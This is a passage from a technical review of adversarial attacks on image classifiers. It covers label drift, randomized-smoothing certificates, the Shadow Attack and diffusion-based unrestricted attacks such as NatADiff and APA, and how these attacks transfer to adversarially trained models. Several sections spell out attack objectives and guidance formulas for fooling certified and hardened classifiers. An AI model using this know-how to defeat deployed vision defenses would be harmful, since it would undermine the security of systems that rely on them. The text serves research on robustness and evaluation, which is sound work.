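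Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other hardened classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These classifiers could have matched people's labels on every image, but they did so only 67.3 percent of the time on average, whereas two participants agreed 81.3 percent of the time. This is good evidence that hardened ImageNet classifiers mislabel images that people label fairly consistently.

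The generator was asked to blend two classes, so the participants' answers don't test whether people see one intended class. Participants also had no "neither" option, so someone looking at an unrecognizable shape still had to call it a lion or a race car, and several people might make the same choice because of its color. Their agreement may therefore overstate how clearly the images show either class.

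### Labels can also change within a norm limit

Norm-bounded tests skip label checks on the assumption that a small change to an image doesn't change its correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption fails on MNIST at commonly used perturbation limits. They looked for changes that alter what people see but not the classifier's answer.

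The automated attack takes a test digit and finds the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then alters the original within the limit, using that image as a guide. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labeled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit.

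| L-infinity limit | Automated attack changed the label | Changes by hand changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified model that is proven to classify 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change within a limit of 0.4. On the automated images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same even when the change makes people see a different digit.

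Undefended models did better on this test. Among the images whose label had changed at the 0.3 limit, an undefended network gave the new label 33 percent of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network never did. Models trained at larger limits agreed with people less often.

These results weaken both positions. Skeptics cannot treat norm-bounded tests as free of label drift, since a classifier may achieve robust accuracy or a certificate at a generous limit by ignoring a real change of class. Nor can critics of norm-bounded robustness take an edited photograph's fairly close match to the original as proof that its class is unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. ScoreAG's edit of the tiger shark had almost the same norm, 18.47, and left the shark in place.

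Generated images would still need label checks even with a better distance measure. An ideal measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With it, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labeled one.

The MNIST limits are large, however. A limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so moderate shades of gray can add or erase a stroke. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues rely on others' work, including a finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. That is about three times the usual limit, so the standard CIFAR-10 scores are probably much less affected.

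At far larger distances, classifiers can keep the original label on images that people may no longer recognize. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 photographs by an L2 distance of about 16 while keeping the attacked classifier's answer correct on every image. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognized only 48.5 percent of them. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. A test that scores answers against the original label would count the classifier as correct on all of these images. The evidence about what people see is thin, because Borji relied mainly on other networks and tested only five people.

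## What a certificate covers and why generated images escape it

A certificate can be mathematically correct and still cover very few of the images an attacker might submit. On this view, a generated image that fools a certified model does not refute the proof, because the image lies outside the region the proof covers. Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing is a good test of this view. It was the first certified defense to work on full-size ImageNet photographs, and *RRISE* (2026), which aims to reduce the computation certificates require, still builds on it.

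### How randomized smoothing works

Smoothing takes a vote among noisy copies of an image x. If f is the ordinary network that classifies each copy (the base classifier) and η is the random noise, the smoothed classifier g follows the rule

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Each entry of η comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones poorly.

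Suppose that f chooses its most frequent class, A, with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed number lies less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 percent of the time.

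The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, so the cloud moves by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. All we know about f is that it chose A for a share pA of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes for A. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers A only on the side that the attacker is moving away from. Even then, the share of votes for A is

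Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and this limit equals R.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger guarantee would require knowing more about f than its vote shares. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares on the original image but makes g classify the changed image differently.

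Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the leading class, then counts the votes for that class among 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence bound on pA. It treats all the remaining probability as pB. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. For each image, there is at most a 0.1 percent chance of a certificate that overstates the classifier's robustness. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* puts the time for 50,000 of them at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

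### How far the guarantee reaches

Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, so that f agrees with itself on 99 of every 100 noisy copies. The radius is then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.

If an attacker moves the image by 1.0, A still keeps at least 63 percent of the votes, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50 percent. The confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly, to about 1.15 when A gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only about 1.9, because 100,000 samples cannot rule out a rare vote for another class.

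A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value moves by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. This is roughly three quarters of one gray level on a scale of 255.

Many ordinary norm-bounded attacks exceed this radius. An L-infinity limit of 4/255, common for hardened ImageNet models, allows L2 norms of up to 6.1, about five times the radius in the example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an attacker can get around a certificate for one norm by working in another, and that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

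Diffusion edits move a photograph much farther. *AdvAD* (2025), which introduces an attack with very small pixel changes, also measures other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Against an undefended ResNet-50, DiffAttack moved the photographs an average L2 distance of 30.5 and ACA moved them 52.4, which are 26 and 45 times the radius in the example. An image generated from scratch has no original and would normally lie even farther from any test photograph. If it typically differed from the nearest one by a quarter of the brightness range in each color channel of each pixel, the distance would be 97.

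The certified radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but heavy noise also hides the object, so adding more noise does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 67 percent of unaltered photographs at σ = 0.25 but on only 44 percent at σ = 1.0, where 12 percent of its answers were both correct and certified to a radius of 3.0.

A much larger L2 radius would be undesirable because it would also include pictures of other objects. The pineapple edit by Tramèr and colleagues had an L2 norm of only 19, and a similar edit that replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry had 22. DiffAttack's average edit is larger than either. A real change of class is much less likely within a radius of 1.16 on photographs of this size.

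### StyleGAN images against a smoothed classifier

Song and colleagues had already fooled certified MNIST models with generated digits. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tried realistic images on one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They made the images with StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator takes style and noise variables as separate inputs. The style variables control features such as pose, color and sometimes which objects appear, while the noise variables control fine detail.

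The attack starts with a randomly generated image and finds the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. It then changes either the style or the noise variables in small steps that raise the probability of that class. It sets no norm limit on the image and stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies it. On images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects, the attack took an average of 6.8 steps when it changed style and 3.7 when it changed noise.

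Poursaeed and colleagues tested the certified model, a ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.5, on 400 images of each type, all cars or cats. They accepted any relevant ImageNet class as correct. They also had workers check the labels of 2,400 images of each type from twelve LSUN classes, with three workers voting on each image.

| Images | Accuracy of the certified model | Majority of workers saw the intended class |
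|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1% | not reported |
| Style attack | 21.7% | 98.7% |
| Noise attack | 37.8% | 99.7% |

Label drift explains little of this loss. The workers' majority label differed from the intended class for about 31 style images and 7 noise images. The 400 images in each certified test were probably the car and cat images from the label check, which had 200 images per class. If so, drift would affect at most 8 percent of the style images and 2 percent of the noise images, even if every disagreement concerned a car or a cat, while accuracy fell by 41 and 25 points, respectively. However, the twelve classes were easy to tell apart, so workers may agree with the intended class less often on ImageNet's similar animal species.

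The images appear to have been optimized against Inception-v3, an undefended network, so the attack seems to have transferred to the smoothed classifier. Optimizing them against the smoothed classifier itself would probably lower its accuracy further. Poursaeed and colleagues do not specify whether the clean images were real photographs or unmodified StyleGAN pictures. If they were photographs, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the generator and not the attack.

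Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that their attack breaks the certified defense. But they report no image that lies within a photograph's certified radius and is classified differently from the photograph, and they acknowledge that their images are far from the originals in Lp distance.

Other kinds of images also cause such failures. In the 2023 paper that introduced DiffAttack, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested a randomized smoothing defense on adversarial images made against Inception-v3. The defense kept 52.8 percent accuracy under DiffAttack, but only 37.1 percent under PI-FGSM, which changes pixels directly, and 29.0 percent under the recoloring attack NCF. They do not report its accuracy on clean photographs, but it kept 74.2 percent under PerC-AL, an attack that barely affected any other network, so DiffAttack may have lowered the defense's accuracy by about 20 points.

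### Certificates on wrong answers

The smoothing procedure can certify any image, including one made by an attacker. It counts votes among noisy copies and never consults the correct label, so a wrong answer can receive a certificate too. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, set out to produce such certificates on purpose. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ that makes a photograph x receive a wrong class y′ with as large a radius as possible. It minimizes

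L(x + δ, y′) + λ_c · C(δ) + λ_tv · TV(δ) + λ_s · Dissim(δ).

Against randomized smoothing, L is the classifier's loss for the wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. When L is low, the classifier gives nearly all the copies the same wrong answer, which produces a large certified radius.

The other three terms are meant to keep the change inconspicuous without limiting its Lp norm:

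- C(δ) penalizes a large average change in any of the three color channels.
- TV(δ), the total variation, penalizes differences between neighboring pixels of δ and so favors smooth patterns over grain.
- Dissim(δ) penalizes changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. If all three change equally, the picture becomes lighter or darker in places but keeps its color balance.

Ghiasi and colleagues also tried a stricter version that uses one gray pattern for all three channels, so that Dissim(δ) is always zero. They repeated the search for each wrong class and kept the best result. On ImageNet, where this would have required 999 searches per photograph, they tried only ten target classes. When the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the three-channel version always found an adversarial image, and the gray version found one for 98.5 percent of images.

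The table compares the average certified radii of natural images and attack images.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack images received larger certified radii on average than natural images. This is true on CIFAR-10 and, barely, on ImageNet at the lowest noise level. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, the attack images received clearly smaller radii, though a search over all 999 wrong classes might have raised them.

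They attacked two other certified defenses on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training to randomized smoothing. At σ = 0.5, it gave natural images an average certified radius of 0.60 and attack images 0.65. CROWN-IBP certifies L-infinity limits by calculating, layer by layer, how far a bounded change could move the network's output. Against this defense, the attack used the same loss term that rewards certificates when the network is trained. With a limit of 2/255, nine small models certified correct labels for an average of 42 percent of natural images and wrong labels for an average of 46 percent of attack images. At 8/255, the averages were 28 and 33 percent.

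These certificates are all true. Suppose a photograph is classified correctly with certified radius R₁, and its altered version is classified wrongly with certified radius R₂. The classifier gives one answer everywhere within R₁ of the photograph and a different answer everywhere within R₂ of the altered image, so the two regions cannot overlap and the images must be at least R₁ + R₂ apart. For a typical CIFAR-10 pair at σ = 0.5, that distance is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, well beyond the radius certified for the photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificate's statement "still technically correct".

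They did not report having people check the labels of the altered images. In one of the errors they show, the classifier labels a black swan as a hook, and a smooth pattern of light and shade seems unlikely to have changed what the picture actually shows. The labels are less certain for CIFAR-10, because its pictures are small.

The Shadow Attack uses no generative model, but it is relevant here because the certification procedure receives only the finished image and treats it the same however it was made. An attacker could also use the same averaged loss to guide a diffusion model toward images for which the classifier assigns nearly all noisy copies to the same wrong class. Poursaeed and colleagues reported no radii, so their results do not show how large the certificates were for their misclassified cars and cats.

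### What a user can infer from a certificate

Suppose a smoothed classifier labels an uploaded picture "cat" with a certified radius of 1.16. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the user can conclude that every picture within 1.16 of the upload would also be labeled "cat". If the user also knows that any tampering moved the original by less than 1.16, they can conclude that it did not change the label.

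That second condition has to come from outside the classifier. The certificate doesn't show how far the upload is from an untampered original, or whether an original exists. For a picture made from scratch, the user learns only that the answer is stable. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns one class for every input, with a constant vote share of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it would certify every picture to a radius of 0.34 even though it would misclassify most of them.

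Published certified accuracy has the same limitation. The 49 percent that Cohen and colleagues report at a radius of 0.5 applies to photographs from the ImageNet test set and changes within that distance. It does not predict accuracy on user uploads if some users generate their images.

A large radius doesn't mean that the network was confident. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing counts a prediction made with 51 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent. If 95 percent of the noisy copies receive the same class, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.82, even if the network was close to undecided on every copy. They instead average the confidence scores and certify that the average stays above a chosen level. This gives the user more information, but a classifier can still be confident in a wrong answer.

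Cullen and colleagues allow that a small radius may be a warning sign, because attacked images often lie near a boundary between classes, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support. On CIFAR-10, Shadow Attack images tended to receive larger certificates than natural images. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, natural images had the larger average radius, but both groups varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.32. If the radii roughly followed normal distributions, a cutoff halfway between the averages would reject about a third of natural images and still accept about a quarter of the attack images. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives the user reliable information to act on.

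Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may reduce security. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows how much the image has to change before the classifier's answer can change, which makes the search more efficient. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that a deployer who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions.

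A certificate gives partial protection by ruling out every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect the way researchers present certificates to create false confidence. They offer no study of users to support this prediction. They make a sounder, mathematical point that a certificate can support a security claim only alongside a separate reason to believe that attackers will stay within the radius.

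### Newer certified models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current certified models on generated images. *AdvAD* comes close. It runs diffusion attacks and a randomized smoothing test, but it leaves the unrestricted attacks out of the smoothing test because they change images so much more. Its own attack follows the steps of a diffusion process without using a generative network. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, this attack raised the smoothed classifier's error rate from 17.3 to 28.2 percent with an average L2 change of 2.41. Even that small change is about two and a half times the largest radius that could be certified at this noise level using 100,000 noisy copies of an image.

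The accuracy figures for generated images therefore come mostly from older models, and newer ones may do better or worse. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) put a guided diffusion model inside the defense, where it turns noise into an image in many small steps. They prove a robustness guarantee for the whole process and report higher certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Such a model might correct some of the odd details in an attack image, or it might leave images from another diffusion model largely intact. Either way, the guarantee still covers only L2 changes.

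*RRISE* replaces most of the 100,000 votes with a second network that predicts how the votes would fall, then uses a one-time conformal calibration to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Conformal calibration normally assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Cohen and colleagues' procedure does not need this assumption, because it samples votes around each submitted image. With *RRISE*, a generated image could break the assumption and cause a new kind of failure, in which the certificate itself is wrong.

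## Why the images fool other architectures

A generated image often fools classifiers that were not used to make it, including networks with very different architectures. The classifiers may share a weakness, since most ImageNet classifiers learn from the same photographs and may pick up the same shortcuts. Or the images may be ambiguous, badly drawn or of another class, so that most classifiers miss the intended class for good reason.

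Collins and colleagues designed their attack, NatADiff, to exploit a weakness that different classifiers share, the only kind that would be evidence against hardened classifiers. They illustrate this with ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. It labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow, a snail as a cockroach, and a power switch as a pay phone. In the bus photograph, the gradient for the wrong class is strongest around the bus and the snow, which suggests that the network associates any vehicle beside a snowbank with snowplows. Other networks could easily learn the same association, because snowplows and snow appear together in almost any collection of photographs.

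### How NatADiff mixes two classes

AdvDiff and similar attacks steer the diffusion model toward a wrong class using only the attacked classifier's gradient. Collins and colleagues found that this guidance barely changes the picture. It adds the kind of faint pattern that a norm-bounded attack would, and such patterns rarely fool other networks. NatADiff is meant to add visible features of the wrong class instead.

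At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the unfinished image x. Its estimate depends on the text prompt, and the difference between the estimates with and without a prompt points toward images that match the prompt. NatADiff uses two such directions. For a tiger that the classifier should call toilet paper, v_true comes from the prompt "tiger" and v_both from "toilet paper and tiger". The adjusted noise estimate is

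ε̂ = ε(x) + (1 − μ)ω · v_true + μρ · v_both − sβ · g

Here ε(x) is the estimate without a prompt, g is the surrogate's gradient toward the wrong class, scaled to length 1, β is the noise level, and s sets the strength of the surrogate's guidance. The weight μ sets how far the image shifts toward the overlap of the two classes. Collins and colleagues used μ = 0.2 and set both ω and ρ to 7.5, which gives the tiger prompt a weight of 6 and the mixed prompt a weight of 1.5.

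NatADiff also uses two techniques to avoid relying on faint patterns or damaging the image. The surrogate scores several transformed copies of the estimated finished image, and the attack averages these scores before computing the gradient. Crops, rotations and shifts tend to disrupt faint patterns, so the averaged gradient favors larger features. During part of the sampling, NatADiff adds noise back and repeats each step five times so that the diffusion model can repair damage. If the surrogate still doesn't give the wrong answer, the attack tries again with a stronger pull, up to five times in all.

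The wrong class can be random or similar to the intended one. To find a similar class, NatADiff compares the class names using CLIP, a model that represents text and images as lists of numbers, and picks the closest match.

### Transfer from a ResNet-50 surrogate

The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong when Collins and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The images in the first four rows started as photographs, and those in the last four were made from scratch. The six ordinary victims include convolutional networks and vision transformers.

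| Images | ResNet-50 | Six ordinary victims | "Adversarially trained" ResNet | "Adversarially trained" Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.3% | 2.9–10.9% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.4–11.8% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 28.4–52.5% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 41.8–53.3% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
| Plain guidance, random class | 99.6% | 25.8–35.0% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
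| Plain guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 29.7–44.3% | 38.7% | 41.1% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 36.8–60.1% | 55.3% | 58.9% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 45.3–72.1% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

DiffAttack and ACA, both from 2023, had already transferred much better than PGD, but they seem to work in different ways. DiffAttack's success depends on how closely the surrogate and victim are related. Its images fooled ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, 52.5 percent of the time when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, but only 17.2 percent when the surrogate was ViT-H, a large vision transformer. ACA images fooled ResNet-152 about half the time with either surrogate (52.7 and 48.1 percent), so much of their effect may come from how heavily the attack redraws the photograph. *SCOOTER* describes ACA images as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main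 object in an abstract way.

The mixed prompt, NatADiff's central idea, contributes less than its other parts. With random wrong classes, plain guidance fooled the nine classifiers (including the surrogate) an average of 39.0 percent of the time. NatADiff reached 52.1 percent without the mixed prompt and 56.8 percent with it. Removing the transformed copies lowered the full attack's average to 48.7 percent, while switching from random to similar classes raised it to 68.2 percent.

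Part of that last gain may come from ImageNet's near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Collins and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes, such as dog breeds, can lead to subtle errors.

### How many errors come from the generator

Collins and colleagues do not report an unguided baseline, which would give the error rate on images made from scratch without an attack, and the clean photographs in the table are no substitute for one. Several of their results suggest that this rate is around 30 percent, but that figure is inferred from their tables rather than measured.

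Plain guidance toward a random class fooled the other classifiers between 26 and 40 percent of the time, and the choice of surrogate made little difference. ResNet-152 misclassified 32.1 percent of the images when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, 34.5 percent with Inception-v3 and 33.4 percent with ViT-H. If the guidance had caused most of these errors, ResNet-50 should have been the most effective surrogate, since it is the most closely related to ResNet-152, but it was the least effective of the three.

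Disrupting the faint pattern brings ResNet-50's error rate close to the other classifiers' rates. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6 percent of the plain-guidance images made to fool it, but only 35.2 percent when Collins and colleagues averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and gray copies of each image. The same treatment reduced PGD's success rate on photographs from 99.4 to 14.5 percent. So about a third of the generated images seem to be hard for ResNet-50 even after most of the attack's effect is gone.

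Weakening the surrogate's influence in NatADiff gives a similar result. At the lowest strength tested, the attack fooled its own surrogate on 30 to 46 percent of images and the other classifiers on 24 to 38 percent. Each setting was tested on only 50 images. The mixed prompt was also still active and may have caused some of the errors.

For VENOM, the unguided baseline was 28 or 60 percent depending on which labels Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used, so each experiment needs its own.

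If plain guidance is an acceptable stand-in for no guidance, we can estimate how much NatADiff adds. Let b be a victim's error rate without the attack and a its error rate under attack. If every image that the victim would have got wrong anyway stays wrong, the attack fools it on this share of the rest:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

For the "adversarially trained" ResNet, a is 65.3 percent and b is 31.4 percent, which gives a corrected share of 49 percent. The corrected share is 50 percent for the "adversarially trained" Inception and between 26 and 59 percent for the ordinary victims. NatADiff still transfers far better than PGD after this correction, but not as well as the raw figures suggest. Any errors that plain guidance caused would make b too high and the corrected share too low.

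### Edited photographs have a much lower baseline

Attacks that edit photographs allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can pass the same photograph through the generator without attacking it. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which introduces the attack APA, reports this baseline. On average, classifiers got 6.8 percent of the original photographs wrong and 7.6 percent of the regenerated ones, so the generator itself added less than one percentage point of error.

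APA first adjusts a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model so that it still reproduces the chosen photograph when the latent code changes. It then alters the latent code to raise the surrogate's loss and steers the last ten denoising steps. To avoid relying on quirks of the surrogate, it averages the gradient over many intermediate versions of the picture, each mixed with the final version and randomly resized, padded or brightened. With the steering turned off, this averaging raised the success rate against other networks from 48.3 to 62.4 percent and lowered it against the surrogate from 96.8 to 92.1 percent, as one would expect if the attack had begun to use weaknesses the networks share.

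With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA-SG fooled nine other ordinary classifiers an average of 75.3 percent of the time and APA-GC 88.0 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for ACA. APA-GC computes the gradient through the sampling steps, while APA-SG approximates it.

A third version changes the text prompt's numerical representation and leaves the latent code unchanged. It fooled the other classifiers 62.1 percent of the time. Its images also stayed much closer to the originals, averaging 0.09 on LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.23 for APA-GC and 0.37 for ACA. Heavy redrawing therefore probably doesn't explain most of these errors, which makes this some of the best evidence that the classifiers share a weakness. But the evaluation didn't include people checking whether the original labels still applied, and even a small edit can change the correct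 label when classes are similar.

These results could also come from a shared sensitivity to certain textures or edges, rather than from a contextual shortcut like snow beside a snowplow. In a plot by Collins and colleagues, ResNet-50's representations of NatADiff images fall between those of the two classes. This is unsurprising because ResNet-50's gradient helped make the images, and it doesn't show whether people would also place them in between.

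### What people see in NatADiff images

Collins and colleagues showed 60 randomly chosen NatADiff images, generated with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, to 22 people. The images came from 148 classes that the researchers considered easy to recognize. Participants said an image showed the intended class in 91 percent of cases, the wrong class in 7 percent and neither in 2 percent.

If the same share of images, 9 percent, had drifted in the main test, and the adversarially trained ResNet was counted as wrong on all of them, they would make up about 14 percent of its apparent errors. Because the estimate comes from only 60 images, the true drift rate could be close to 20 percent, which would bring the share of apparent errors close to 30 percent. Label drift alone is therefore a poor explanation for why images from these easy classes transfer.

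The check is less informative about the rest of ImageNet, where untrained people often can't name the class. It also combined results for random and similar wrong classes, and did not separate images that fooled many classifiers from those that fooled only ResNet-50. Participants could choose the intended class, the wrong class or neither, but not both. Someone who saw a tiger partly made of toilet paper would probably have chosen the tiger, even though a classifier's answer of "toilet paper" would have been partly justified.

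When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate rose steadily from 52.1 to 69.5 percent. At high values, some images showed both the intended class and the wrong one, and others showed only the wrong one. Even so, one automatic quality score improved from 26.1 to 32.0. The researchers chose 0.2 because they found no such images when they looked through the results at that value, but their participants still saw the wrong class in 7 percent of cases.

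Poor image quality can also raise transfer. NatADiff reached its highest average success rate, 73.2 percent, with ViT-H as the surrogate and random wrong classes. Collins and colleagues attribute this partly to visible defects in the images, but a ranking by transfer alone would still put these images first.

Fazlija and colleagues tested images made against their hardened ResNet-50 on four other networks, none of them adversarially trained. There was almost no rank correlation between how unmodified an image looked to people and how many of the networks it fooled, which counts against the idea that images transfer simply because they look altered.

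The result has two limits. The 6,924 attack images received 17,300 ratings, or about 2.5 each. Ratings this noisy would hide a moderate correlation if the comparison was made image by image. More importantly, the ratings don't record which class people saw, so they can't rule out label drift.

### How hard the hardened victims are

Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training offered no meaningful robustness to their attack, NatADiff. It fooled the "adversarially trained" Inception 66.8 percent of the time and the ordinary Inception-v3 68.3 percent.

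PGD images from ResNet-50 transfer badly to almost every model, and they fooled even the ordinary ResNet-152 only 5.2 percent of the time. Their low success rates against the two victims, 4.9 and 8.1 percent, therefore don't show that the victims are robust to smaller changes. Testing that would require measuring each victim's accuracy under a strong attack that uses that victim's weights.

Collins and colleagues do not give that figure or the training method. For both victim models, they cite a report on a 2017 contest between attacks and defenses. Both are probably like the older networks that Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested, which were adversarially trained with one-step attacks. If so, strong white-box attacks would probably defeat them, and NatADiff's success against them is little evidence of how it would perform against models trained with PGD.

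The APA results include a better comparison. The table gives error rates when the surrogate is ViT-B, a vision transformer. Inc-v3ens3 is an older adversarially trained Inception network, and ViT-B-CvSt is an adversarially trained vision transformer.

| Images | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Inc-v3ens3 | ViT-B-CvSt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| tAdv (texture changes) | 22.8% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
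| DiffPGD-MI (pixel changes, then diffusion) | 40.9% | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| NCF (recoloring) | 25.3% | 27.4% | 35.8% |
| ACA | 58.8% | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| APA-SG | 67.6% | 66.8% | 45.6% |
| APA-GC | 74.8% | 72.5% | 42.1% |

Against APA-GC, the older hardened network did almost as badly as the ordinary one, while ViT-B-CvSt's error rate was about 30 percentage points lower. ViT-B-CvSt is the target model most closely related to the surrogate, which should have made it easier to attack. The claim that adversarial training offers no protection is therefore too broad, although ViT-B-CvSt's error rate of 42 percent is still five times the rate on clean photographs.

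The attacks also rank differently on the hardened ViT-B-CvSt. ACA, which alters photographs more than APA does, was the most effective. Recoloring fooled this model more often than it fooled either Inception network, but attacks based on textures or pixel changes had little effect. This pattern fits a model that has learned to ignore fine detail but still depends on color and overall content. Label drift could also account for more of the successes here, because the attacks that work best on this model change the picture most. Results from one model are not conclusive, but Fazlija and colleagues' hardened ResNet-50 also withstood most diffusion edits, even when the attacker had its weights.

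*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to attacking the older kind of victim model. Most diffusion attacks have to store every intermediate step to compute a gradient, which limits how many steps they can use. IDATA runs two linked copies of the latent code and reconstructs each earlier step from them when needed, which cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes in one test. It also changes only the coarse, low-frequency part of the latent code, on the theory that different networks all rely on broad shapes and structure.

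When the surrogate was Mixer-B, which is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer, IDATA fooled four adversarially trained Inception-type networks between 56.5 and 65.6 percent of the time. The average was 62.8 percent, compared with 61.0 for ACA and 47.5 for DiffAttack. One of the four, an Inception-v3, made more errors than the ordinary Inception-v3 (64.4 against 60.6 percent). Pan and colleagues do not describe how these four networks were trained or report their error rates on clean photographs. Those rates could be substantial, since the ordinary Inception-v3 got 19.5 percent of clean photographs wrong in their setup.

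Their own test also casts doubt on the theory that coarse features are the main shared weakness. If they were, restricting the changes to low frequencies should have raised average success. Average success instead fell slightly, from 67.3 to 65.0 percent, although the images looked closer to the originals.

### Hardened surrogates

Nearly all of these transfer tests use ordinary networks as surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether images made with adversarially trained surrogates fool other networks more often. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a perturbation limit of 2/255. They then used eight surrogates, four ordinary and four adversarially trained, to alter 2,000 photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel, and tested the resulting images on sixteen larger networks. The table shows the larger networks' average accuracy.

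| Surrogate | Hardened victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Hardened victims resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones when the surrogate was ordinary, but much worse when the surrogate was hardened. Similar differences appeared between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. In a picture of an ostrich, their hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disrupts the bird's overall shape should affect any network that has learned to recognize that shape.

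The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example pictures from norm-bounded attacks, not on generated images. The attack limit was also eight times the limit used to train the hardened models. With full access to the weights, PGD reduced the hardened ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.6 percent to 31.5 percent at the training limit and to 13.2 percent at twice that limit.

Still, the result suggests that tests with ordinary surrogates could make hardened models look safer than they are. The 42.1 percent error rate for ViT-B-CvSt under APA-GC might rise if the attacker used a hardened surrogate. None of the attacks on generated images discussed here was tested with a hardened surrogate against a hardened target.

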